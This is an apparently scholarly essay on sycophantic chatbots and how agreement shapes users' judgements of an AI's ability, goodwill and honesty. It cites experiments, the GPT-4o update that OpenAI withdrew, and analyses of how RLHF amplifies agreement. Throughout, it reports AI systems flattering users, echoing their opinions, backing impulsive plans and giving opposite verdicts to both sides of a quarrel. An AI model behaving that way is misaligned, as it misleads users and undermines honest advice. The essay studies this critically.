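Real chatbots rarely echo the user every time, which makes the echoing harder to detect. An aid that repeats the user's opinion half of the time and guesses the rest of the time agrees with the user in 75% of cases, almost the same as the good aid's 74%. Overall, it is right only 65% of the time, compared with 90% for the good aid. A user who only counted agreements would need thousands of questions to tell the two apart, and checking a few answers would be much quicker.

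### Users who overrate themselves

Inference from agreement can fail even if the aid is completely independent. The formula can also be written as

P(agree) = ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

In this form, the aid's accuracy is multiplied by 2*p* − 1, which measures how much better than chance the user is. If the user is right half the time, this factor is zero, and good and bad aids agree with them equally often. If the user is usually wrong, the more accurate aid agrees less often.

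Suppose the user still believes that they are right 80% of the time, but they badly misunderstand the topic and are right only 30% of the time. A good aid now agrees with them in 34% of cases, and a guessing aid in 50%. Five agreements in a row should therefore lower the probability that the aid is good from 50% to 13%. The user, relying on the wrong value of *p*, raises it to 88%.

Lu and Yin similarly warn that people who overrate their own judgment may rely too much on models that share their biases and too little on models that could correct them. In the researchers' first experiment, the confident majority was wrong on six of the first 20 cases, and the model with 100% agreement repeated all six mistakes.

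The formula may also help explain why one study found little effect of agreement. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. An algorithm agreed with each participant's first prediction in nine, five or one of ten difficult cases. People who saw the most agreement did not rely on the algorithm noticeably more in later cases. Participants were right in only 45% of the difficult cases, so agreement with them was almost no evidence that the algorithm was accurate, and they may have been sensible to ignore the agreement. Lu and Yin had instead varied agreement on cases where people felt confident.

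This explanation is uncertain, because Fogliato and colleagues' participants reported only slightly less confidence in the difficult cases than in the easy ones. They also had other grounds for judging the algorithm, since the researchers had told them it was well calibrated and it gave a probability with each prediction.

The one effect of agreement in this study was that participants who received no feedback became more confident in their own predictions when the algorithm agreed with them more often. This could make the error in the worked example grow, because an agreeable aid would raise the user's estimate of *p*, and the user would then take the next agreement as stronger evidence that the aid is competent. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether this happens.

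### Confidence without discovery

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* how an agreeable chatbot could inflate a user's confidence even if the user reasons well and the chatbot states nothing false. In their analysis, a user looking for a pattern forms a hypothesis and asks a chatbot for more examples. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the real pattern, so with enough of them the user will come to favour the hypothesis closest to the truth. An agreeable chatbot draws them from the user's hypothesis, but the user, unaware of this, treats each example as independent evidence.

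Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all the hypotheses that users might propose and the examples they would then receive, belief in each hypothesis stays exactly where it was:

E[*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁)] = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

Here *d*₀ is what the user had seen at the start and *d*₁ is the chatbot's example. Users make no progress as a group, but each user sees one example after another that fits their own hypothesis and becomes more certain of it.

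They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule, and a chatbot gave them a new sequence after each guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "increases by two". If the chatbot replies to that guess with 8, 10, 12, the sequence fits both rules, so it can't expose the mistake.

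Only 5.9% of the people who used an ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on a 100-point scale with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random sequences. A chatbot instructed to pick sequences that fitted the participant's guess had similar results to the ordinary one, with 8.4% of people finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. The discovery rate was 11.8% with a chatbot that was instructed to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but was given no instructions about which sequences to choose. The choice of examples therefore seems to have done more harm than an enthusiastic manner.

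Of the participants given sequences chosen to contradict their guess, 14.1% found the rule, which was not significantly more than the 8.4% who found it with confirming sequences. People given random sequences were the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, so the size of the fall in confidence is uncertain.

Batista and Griffiths showed that a chatbot can make people surer of a mistaken view. People may then judge its later answers against that view, so the results bear indirectly on ability, although the study did not ask participants how competent they thought the chatbot was. The random sequences were the most informative, but they left most people less sure of themselves and still without the rule, which may not look like competent help to the person receiving it.

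Advice that favours a user's opinion can still moderate it by supplying enough new information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people stated which way they were leaning on a range of economic and social decisions, talked to a chatbot, and then decided. The chatbot's advice was disproportionately sympathetic to each person's initial leaning, but the conversations still brought people's decisions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations.

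### When agreement becomes excessive

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, participants most trusted the model that always agreed, but that model could only answer yes or no. A chatbot can also vary how enthusiastically it agrees, and this seems to affect how competent people think it is.

In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had people read about conflicts at work or in private life, together with one of five levels of reply from an AI assistant to the person involved. Critical replies challenged the person's view, neutral ones took no side, and affirmative ones gave polite, limited support. Sycophantic replies took the person's side and praised them, and hyper-sycophantic replies glorified them. After each reply, participants rated how competent, credible and knowledgeable the assistant seemed, and how far they trusted it. The study had 501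 valid responses on personal conflicts and 502 on work conflicts.

Trust and perceived competence both rose from critical to neutral or affirmative replies, then fell when the replies became sycophantic. The fall was clearest in work conflicts and disagreements about tasks, and seemed milder in some conflicts about personal relationships. Participants' ratings of how sycophantic the assistant seemed rose most sharply between the affirmative and sycophantic levels, which is also where perceived competence began to fall.

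This pattern fits the worked example. A competent adviser might well offer limited support, but effusive support is more likely to come from an aid that would have said the same to anyone. Yu and Rau included a question very close to this, about whether the assistant would have agreed even if the person had clearly been in the wrong. The tone of a single reply can lead readers to suspect that the assistant is echoing the user, even if they haven't counted how often it agrees.

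The study can't show that agreement itself caused the fall, because praise and warmth changed along with it from one level to the next. Participants also answered questions about whether the assistant was just telling the user what they wanted to hear, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. They read about conflicts that the researchers had prepared, whereas someone in a real quarrel may find strong support more convincing because they already believe they are right.

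### Questions with answers and questions without

Mayer and colleagues' feedback loop can correct a mistaken impression of ability only if the user learns how the advice turned out.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether an assistant's past accuracy affects how persuasive it is. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that argued for a preassigned answer. For some participants the assistant had been right in every earlier conversation, and for others it had been wrong in every one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant later persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so the assistant that had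 always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right.

These assistants argued for their assigned answers whatever the participant thought, so they were not agreement-seeking. The results show what happens to the loop when outcomes are missing. Even with feedback, the loop worked imperfectly. In the last conversation of the first experiment, which was about a question the participant had felt unsure about, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of people.

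Feedback also weakens the effect of agreement. Lu and Yin repeated their speed-dating study with 466 people, but told them after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Reliance then depended on the model's accuracy, and earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on it. People who learned that their model was 80% accurate still considered it more competent if it had agreed with them more, but they didn't rely on it more. Lu and Yin suggest that people doubted their own judgment when an accurate model had often disagreed with them, which in the worked example means that they lowered their estimate of *p* after learning *q*.

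In Pescetelli and Yeung's experiment, participants who learned whether each of their answers was right based their competence ratings mainly on the advisers' accuracy. Even so, they gave somewhat higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more.

In an early study, people answering factual questions trusted an agreement-seeking chatbot less than a standard one. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever the user said. Everyone had to consult their chatbot on the first question but could ignore it on the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 (94%) used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 (58%) of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

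Opinion discussions have produced the opposite result. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss a four-day working week, social media moderation and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of the same model. One version was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.73 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.26 for the default version. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default. In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic replies increased performance trust, or belief in the aid's capability.

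Feedback explains much of this difference. No outcome will show whether a four-day week should become standard, so users judge an answer by their own opinion and count every agreement as a success. Carro's questions had correct answers, which half of the participants in each group saw before moving on to the next question. Among users of the sycophantic chatbot, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half who saw the answers. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Carro tested the change in each half separately and did not test whether the two changes differed.

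However, seeing the correct answers can't be the whole explanation. Of the 29 people who followed the sycophantic chatbot throughout, 13 had seen the answers and 16 had not, so many people must have stopped following it without proof that it was wrong. Of the 16 who had not seen them, 15 still said the chatbot's responses were unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 attributed this to its tendency to agree with them.

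They could have worked this out from their own uncertainty. Someone who picks a month at random has a one in twelve chance of being right, and an independent aid, however accurate, will pick the same month only one time in twelve. If the aid immediately confirms the guess, the user has good reason to suspect that it is just repeating it. People often know when they are guessing at a fact, but few would call their view of a quarrel or of plastic bags a guess, so agreement on such matters is much less likely to make them suspicious.

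The studies also differ in how agreeable their chatbots were. Carro acknowledges that the sycophantic version exaggerated its agreement, and rejected 70 other participants, in some cases because the chatbot had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. Carro therefore compared an extreme chatbot with an ordinary one, while the main difference in Naveed and Fain was between an ordinary chatbot and a more independent one. If trust follows an inverted U, rising with agreement up to a point and then falling, the two comparisons could give opposite results even for the same kind of question.

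Naveed and Fain's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Their most agreeable version had instructions to side with the user even if that made it less accurate, and it kept the correct answer under pressure only 8.7% of the time. People who discussed opinions with it did not trust it significantly less than others trusted the default version. They had no outcomes to learn from and perhaps did not feel that they were guessing. As in Yu and Rau's study, though, tone varied along with agreement, and each participant used only one version, so they could not compare versions.

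People who learn from outcomes that an aid is wrong may still not know why. Jones and colleagues asked the participants who had received feedback whether the assistant had made honest mistakes or was under instructions to mislead them. Those whose assistant was always wrong rated the two explanations about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The assistant was following instructions, and could have answered correctly without them. Users of an agreement-seeking aid may likewise attribute a bad answer to lack of ability when the aid could have answered correctly if they had not first told it what they thought.

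## Benevolence and purpose: whether flattery imitates goodwill

A user who blames a bad answer on an aid's lack of ability may still believe that the aid was trying to help them. This belief is perceived benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model, and its nearest equivalent in Lee and See's model is purpose. Agreement-seeking could affect both if people take agreement as a sign that an aid cares about them.

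An argument that this appearance of care is counterfeit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users infer goodwill from supportive behaviour.
2. Agreement-seeking produces supportive behaviour.
3. It does so without regard for what is good for the user.
4. So agreement-seeking raises perceived benevolence without any real benevolence behind it.

The comparison with counterfeiting goes back to *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, the Greek writer Plutarch's essay from around AD 100 on how to tell a flatterer from a friend (translated by Frank Cole Babbitt, 1927). Plutarch compares the flatterer to false gold, which imitates only the shine of real gold. In his account, flattery works because friendship is pleasant. Friends also give praise and enjoy the same things, so he warns against suspecting everyone who is agreeable. Constant fault-finding doesn't prove friendship either. Supportive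 behaviour alone does not separate a flatterer from a friend, so the argument depends heavily on its claim that agreement-seeking disregards the user's good.

### Whether support looks like goodwill

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, researchers at Oxford, Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute tested what support people want and what they think they get from AI. They asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths) much more from other people than from AI. Ratings for practical information did not differ significantly between the two.

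Another 391 people discussed their situation with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. Those who used the affirming chatbot rated its emotional support about half a standard deviation higher and its esteem support about three-quarters of a standard deviation higher, but they did not rate its information significantly better. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone, so this is fairly good evidence that affirming someone's views makes an aid seem more caring. However, the researchers used a second step to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, which could also have removed some warmth.

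*The Social Sycophancy Scale* breaks the impression down further, sorting eight statements into three groups. Uncritical agreement means supporting the user's viewpoint without disagreeing or questioning their assumptions. Obsequiousness means excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favour. Excitement means enthusiasm for the conversation. The researchers developed the scale with 877 people in three samples, each of whom read someone else's conversation with a chatbot and then rated the chatbot.

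The researchers used the first sample to help choose the statements. The correlations below come from the second and third samples, which had 291 and 295 people. The empathy questionnaire covered whether the chatbot showed genuine concern for the user's well-being, which is close to perceived benevolence.

| How the chatbot seemed | Correlation with perceived empathy (second sample, third sample) | Correlation with trust (second sample, third sample) |
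|---|---|---|
| Uncritically agreeing | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequious | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excited | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |

People who thought a chatbot agreed uncritically also tended to find it more empathetic, as the counterfeit argument predicts. But they did not trust it more, which is puzzling if benevolence raises trust, as Mayer and colleagues propose.

One possible explanation is that agreement and obsequiousness tend to occur together (their correlation was 0.61 in the second sample and 0.49 in the third), so distrust of obsequious chatbots could hide a benefit from agreement. With obsequiousness held constant, the partial correlation between agreement and trust, calculated from the published figures, is 0.19 in the second sample and 0.23 in the third. With excitement also held constant, it is about 0.18 and 0.14. Agreement without fawning may therefore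 go with slightly higher trust. But the same people gave all the ratings at the same time, so the ratings cannot show that one impression caused another. Another possible explanation is that agreement made the chatbot seem kinder but less able or honest, and the effects on trust cancelled out.

People who talk to a chatbot themselves seem to mind its independence. In Naveed and Fain's opinion discussions, the accuracy-first version was instructed to stay respectful, but it averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. The accuracy-first version scored significantly lower than all three others on both respect and satisfaction, although its trust rating was significantly lower only than the default version's. Respect differs from benevolence because someone can respect a person without caring about them. But the result fits Plutarch's complaint that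 people treat those who criticise their mistakes as enemies and see those who praise the same mistakes as kind.

Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people objected to the disagreement itself or to how the chatbot expressed it. Plutarch allows for both in his essay, because he warns that badly timed criticism drives people towards flatterers.

An aid's independence also does not prove that it serves its users better, at least on easy tasks. Naveed and Fain had 198 other people draft two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. Those who used the accuracy-first version, the more independent one, added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used a mildly sycophantic version, but the two groups' final emails did not differ significantly in quality.

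### Wishes and interests

Doing good to someone can mean giving them what they want or doing what is best for them. Suppose a person writes a furious resignation letter late at night and asks an aid whether to send it. They want to hear yes, but if they have no other job and will feel differently in the morning, waiting is better for them.

The benevolent mentor in Mayer and colleagues' example would probably tell the letter-writer to wait a day before deciding. But Lee and See define benevolence as aligned motives. If the letter-writer wants to send the letter, an aid that encourages them to send it is aligned with their motives.

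A defender of Lee and See could reply that the letter-writer's real goal is a better working life, and that the encouraging aid is not aligned with that goal. This is reasonable, since Lee and See define trust in terms of achieving a person's goals, which can be long-term. But it rules out the flatterer only after somebody has decided which of the user's goals count. The mentor example has that decision built in, because it treats the protégé's career as the goal that counts.

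A flatterer can seem benevolent even under the 1995 definition, because it concerns what the trustor believes about the trustee. A letter-writer who is sure that resigning is right will see encouragement to resign as help. Only someone who can compare the trustor's belief with the trustee's actual concern can use the definition to tell the flatterer from the mentor.

An aid can put users' interests first and still respect their right to make their own decisions. It can tell the letter-writer that waiting seems wiser, then help improve the letter if they still want to send it. Helping with the letter is not agreement-seeking, which concerns the aid's answers and not whether it does what the user asks. An aid that kept overruling adults for their own good would be overbearing, and on matters of taste, such as the colour of a bedroom wall, what a person wants may simply be what is good for them.

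Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation. If a trustee's motives will clearly lead them to do what the trustor wants, the two can cooperate without trust, because the trustor has little to fear. Likewise, someone who wants only agreement from an agreement-seeking aid risks nothing by asking for its opinion. They become vulnerable when they act on it, because their job is then at stake.

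### How to expose a flatterer

Plutarch distinguishes friends from flatterers by the purpose of their pleasantness. A perfume and a medicine can both smell pleasant, but the perfume exists only to please, while the medicine's smell is incidental to its use. Similarly, a flatterer does whatever is agreeable, while a friend does what they ought to do, whether or not it is agreeable. Plutarch compares the friend to a physician who sometimes prescribes a soothing bath and sometimes a foul-smelling drug, in both cases to make the patient well.

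Nobody can observe a purpose directly, so Plutarch also suggests tests of behaviour. One is to pretend to change your mind. If you criticise an acquaintance and later praise him, the flatterer will first claim to have long disliked the man, then happily agree with the praise. Plutarch has no use for a friend who nods whenever he does, because his shadow does that better. Researchers now apply essentially the same test to language models when they repeat a question with the opposite opinion attached.

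A second test is to give the flatterer absurd advice, or make senseless corrections to the flatterer's writing, and see whether the flatterer accepts them. A chatbot user could do the same by proposing a change that plainly makes a document worse. This works only if the user knows enough to recognise a bad change, so it is least useful to the people who need the most help.

Plutarch warns of false frankness. A clever flatterer knows that friends speak frankly, so he makes a show of criticism but confines it to trifles. Asked to look over a wretched piece of writing, he complains about the rough paper and the careless copyist. Plutarch compares this to using a surgeon's lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient who has tumours. An aid could do the same by correcting the commas in the resignation letter while calling the decision to resign courageous.

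To detect this kind of flattery, the user has to notice whether the aid ever contradicts them on something that matters. Counting disagreements would not expose it, because an aid can disagree about minor points such as comma placement and still agree about everything the user cares about. A single disagreement shows only that the aid does not always echo the user.

### When people discount praise

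Plutarch's flatterers gather around wealth and power, and leave when these are gone. Social psychologists later studied how flatterers' motives affect the people they flatter. In *Ingratiation* (1964), Edward E. Jones treated conforming to another person's opinions as one of the main ways to win their favour, along with complimenting them. Jones also described a dilemma. The more someone depends on another person's favour, the more reason they have to flatter that person, and the more obvious their motive becomes.

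People can judge an obvious motive harshly. In Roos Vonk's research on the "slime effect" (1998), people formed very negative impressions of someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates. In later work (2002), Vonk found that people who were flattered judged the flatterer more favourably than onlookers did.

These findings suggest two reasons why users might not discount a chatbot's agreement. First, an employee who praises the boss may want a promotion, but a chatbot has nothing obvious to gain from its user. The company behind it benefits if users return, but the company does not appear in the conversation. Second, users are the recipients of the flattery, so they may judge it more kindly than an observer would.

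The difference between recipients and onlookers affects how to read the evidence on trust. The people who distrusted obsequious chatbots in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* were reading other people's conversations, as were the people who trusted effusive replies less in Yu and Rau's study. In Naveed and Fain's study, participants talked to the chatbot themselves, and those given the most sycophantic version did not trust it significantly less than others trusted the default one. Vonk's findings would predict this pattern, but it is only suggestive because the studies also differed in their chatbots, topics and questions about trust.

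### Whether a machine can counterfeit goodwill

An obvious objection to the counterfeit argument is that counterfeiting requires an intent to deceive, and a language model may not have any motives at all. Plutarch compares the flatterer to a mirror that catches other people's feelings, but a mirror does this without pretending to care.

Lee and See would look for the motive in the designers' intentions. By this reasoning, an agreeable chatbot only imitates goodwill if its makers built it to win users over regardless of the users' interests.

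In the best-documented case, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

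The fuller account also explains how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

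OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the problem. The model did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. OpenAI says that it designed ChatGPT's personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that these qualities can have unintended side effects. The designers' intentions do supply the missing motive, but in this case the motive was fairly good.

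A better reply to the objection is that a counterfeit does not require intent. Some harmless flies have come to look like wasps because birds avoid the ones that do, though no fly means to deceive a bird. In the same way, training on users' approval can make supportive replies more common because users like them, whether or not the support is good for users. The counterfeit argument requires only that signs of goodwill appear for reasons not tied closely enough to the user's good, so "mimicry" may be a more accurate word than "counterfeit".

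This reply also shows that the third premise is too strong. OpenAI notes that users' ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval depends partly on whether an answer helped, so it is more accurate to say that agreement-seeking has too little regard for the user's good than that it has none.

OpenAI also publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. The October 2025 version states the goal of creating models that are useful, safe and "aligned with the needs of users and developers", and needs are closer to interests than to wishes.

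In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness, the foundation, means that models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of it. A user's wishes are therefore strong evidence of what they value, but not identical to it. Faithfulness resembles the aligned motives in Lee and See's account of benevolence, while care is closer to the mentor's concern for the protégé.

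Such a document provides information about purpose, in Lee and See's sense, and could give users a reason to trust a model. But the GPT-4o update shows that it is weak evidence of how a particular model behaves. Lee and See cite research finding that trust suffers especially when managers act against the intentions they have conveyed. A chatbot's agreement could damage trust in this way only if users knew the stated intentions and recognised the agreement as a breach of them.

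### A loving supporter and a person in distress

Some supporters are sincere but mistaken. A father who believes that his daughter's dull novel is brilliant encourages her out of real goodwill, even though his praise is false. She would be right to see him as benevolent, and her only mistake would be relying on his literary judgment. If he would still admire the book after she lost faith in it, he is not agreement-seeking, because his opinion does not depend on hers.

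A harder case is a father who supports whatever his daughter decides because he loves her. He agrees whether she thinks her novel is finished or needs another year. Because his opinion depends on hers, he meets the definition of agreement-seeking, but he is also benevolent. The definition alone therefore does not show that agreement-seeking lacks goodwill. Whether a trustee agrees out of concern or for some other reason is a factual question. For a chatbot, the evidence has to come from how its developers trained it and how it behaves when a user's wishes and interests conflict.

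The daughter has other ways to judge her father. He may have looked after her when she was ill or lent her money he could hardly spare. Plutarch's essay likewise distinguishes friends, who readily take on difficult service that requires sacrifice, from flatterers, who make excuses. A chatbot sacrifices nothing when it supports users, so they cannot test its goodwill in this way.

Validation can also be what a person needs. Someone who has just lost a parent may benefit more from sympathy than from an accurate analysis of the medical decisions they made. A supportive reply then serves both their wishes and their interests, and it would be strange to call it counterfeit merely because the aid would have been equally supportive of anyone.

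In many such cases, an aid can comfort people without changing its answer. It can acknowledge that someone feels guilty without agreeing that they are guilty. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology make a similar distinction. LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that they use "numerical sycophancy" for moving a factual answer towards the user's belief, and "verbal sycophancy" for flattery, reassurance and tone. They suggest that more verbal sycophancy could encourage a new, unsure employee, while an experienced manager might trust a blunter aid more. Their experiment will vary both kinds in the aid's answers and measure the quality of people's decisions, but they have not yet reported results.

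The separation is not always possible. A bereaved person may want to hear that they could not have done any more, and a kind friend might say so even when it is false. Goodwill therefore does not always require independence from what the person wants to hear. Unlike an agreement-seeking aid, the friend can judge when the comfort is worth the inaccuracy, and is willing to speak up if the same person is later about to do something harmful. The GPT-4o update failed in the second respect, since it also supported anger and impulsive plans.

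In the longest experiment on affirming AI, it made people feel better for a while but did not seem to bring wider benefits. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 1,364 people were randomly assigned to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Those with the affirming chatbot felt better after their conversations than the other users did, but their general emotional well-being was no different. They also did not feel significantly more understood by other people, and were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

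These results provide little evidence about grief. The researchers chose topics on which the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because they wanted to study situations where uncritical validation could do harm. The experiment therefore tests affirmation where a user's wishes and interests are likely to conflict, which is also where the counterfeit argument is strongest.

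### Benevolence over time

Mayer and colleagues make two propositions about how trust develops, both based on the assumption that people learn about benevolence slowly. Under Proposition 3, integrity has its most noticeable effect on trust before the trustor has meaningful information about the trustee's benevolence. Under Proposition 4, the effect of perceived benevolence increases as the relationship develops.

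A chatbot can give apparent evidence of benevolence in its first reply. People rated the affirming chatbot higher on understanding and care after only one conversation. This undermines the reasoning behind Proposition 3 more than the proposition itself, which covers only the period before such evidence is available, though with a chatbot that period may last only minutes.

Lee and See note that trust in machines can develop in a different order from trust between people. Trust between people often begins with predictable behaviour, moves on to a sense that the other person is dependable, and ends in faith, which resembles benevolence. In Muir and Moray's experiment, where operators had read about the automation's purpose, faith came first. Lee and See conclude that trust need not pass through performance, process and purpose in a fixed order. A chatbot's agreement could similarly produce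 early faith, even if the user has read nothing about the chatbot's purpose.

The three-week experiment bears on Proposition 4, but it does not test it directly. The proposition concerns how much weight people give to benevolence, which differs from how benevolent they think the trustee is. Suppose that *B* is the difference in perceived benevolence between an affirming aid and a neutral one, and that *w* is the weight people give to benevolence when deciding how far to trust. The part of the difference in trust that comes from benevolence is then

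difference in trust = *w* × *B*

Proposition 4 predicts that *w* will grow, but the researchers measured something close to *B*, by asking people how well the chatbot understood them. Users of both the affirming and the neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood over the weeks, and the increase was steeper among users of the affirming one. None of the other ratings people gave after each conversation, such as mood or certainty, rose over time.

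If *w* and *B* were both growing, the difference in trust should widen from week to week. The closest weekly measure was how inclined people were to seek personal advice from their chatbot instead of from friends and family. On a 7-point scale, users of the affirming chatbot were 0.37 points closer than users of the neutral one to treating the two sources as equals. This difference appeared early and persisted, but showed no clear sign of the widening expected from Proposition 4. Three weeks may be too short for the widening to appear, and being inclined to ask for advice is not the same as trusting it.

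Feeling understood does seem to affect people's choices, even if its influence does not grow. In a statistical analysis of why people might be more inclined to ask the affirming chatbot, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, while greater certainty did not account for it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

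Mayer and colleagues' definition of benevolence implies a specific attachment to the trustor, which the three-week experiment made impossible. The researchers reset the chat history after every conversation, so the chatbot knew no more about a participant in the twelfth conversation than it had in the first. Participants still felt increasingly understood with both the neutral and the affirming chatbot, but the rise was steeper with the affirming one. Feeling understood is not quite the same as believing that someone cares, but this difference is the clearest evidence so far that agreement can strengthen an impression of closeness even when the other party is forming no attachment.

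## Integrity and process: when agreement lowers perceived honesty and when it raises it

A person can feel that an aid understands them without believing that its answers are honest. Honesty falls under integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model, and the nearest equivalent in Lee and See's model is process. An agreement-seeking aid does badly on both, but its user often cannot see this, and the agreement can make the aid look fair and principled.

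### Two verdicts on one quarrel

Suppose Maya and Tom share a flat and quarrel because Tom held a party the night before Maya's exam. Each describes the quarrel to the same aid and claims to have been in the right, and the aid agrees with both. It tells Maya that flatmates owe each other quiet before an exam, and Tom that people should be free to have friends round in their own home.

The aid fails two of Mayer and colleagues' standards of integrity, being consistent and keeping to its word. It gave the two flatmates opposite verdicts on the same party, and it dropped each principle when the other flatmate asked.

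Language models quite often clear both sides of the same conflict. Naveed and Fain gave the four versions of their model 1,591 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, each told once in the original account and once from the opposing side. The default version cleared both sides 24.6% of the time, and the version told to side with the user did so 62.7% of the time. Clearing both sides can be consistent, since people can fall out without either of them behaving badly, and even the accuracy-first version did it 19.4% of the time. But all the versions judged the same conflicts, so the conflicts can't explain the gap between 19.4% and 62.7%.

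Naveed and Fain also tested whether a model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics changes when the user says they really like or really dislike the work. Excluding ties, the default version gave more positive feedback with the remark than without it in 94.7% of comparisons when the user liked the work and in 2.2% when they disliked it. A model whose feedback did not depend on the user's opinion would score about 50% in both cases. The accuracy-first version came closer, at 65.2% and 7.1%, but its feedback still shifted toward the user's opinion. These comparisons record only the direction of each change, so some changes may have been slight.

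Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, integrity requires principles that the trustor accepts. An aid that always agrees with whoever is asking follows a consistent rule, but few people who want an honest opinion would accept that rule. The aid is at fault because it presents its verdict as independent when the verdict depends on who is listening. Taking someone's side can be honest when that is the agreed role. A barrister argues for whichever client is paying, and people don't call this dishonest because they know that arguing one side is the job. Similarly, if Maya had asked an aid to make the best case for her, it could have sided with her honestly.

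Whether the process is suitable also depends on the user's goal. A process that starts from Maya's own opinion can't help her find out whether she owes Tom an apology, but it may be good enough if she only wants to vent.

### How training produces agreement

Chatbots acquire this tendency partly from reinforcement learning, as OpenAI found with its GPT-4o update. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second system called a reward model scores each reply. Developers train the reward model on people's choices between pairs of replies. If people favour agreeable replies a little more than the replies deserve, the reward model learns to score such replies too highly, and the chatbot learns to produce more of them.

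*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) gave early evidence of such a preference. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, people can favour replies that agree with the user even when those replies are no more truthful.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will strengthen the tendency. It does so if, among the replies that the model already tends to give, those that endorse the user's belief earn a higher average reward than those that don't. For a small amount of training, the effect is roughly

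change in *a* ≈ β × *a*(1 − *a*) × (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Here *a* is the share of replies that endorse the user's belief, *R*₁ is the average reward for those replies, *R*₀ is the average reward for the rest, and β is how strongly training favors higher-reward replies. Suppose a model endorses a mistaken belief half the time, and these replies score 0.4 higher on average. If β is 1, the share rises by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1, from 50% to about 60%.

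In their computational experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every set-up. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing. This penalty would leave in place whatever agreement the model showed before this stage of training.

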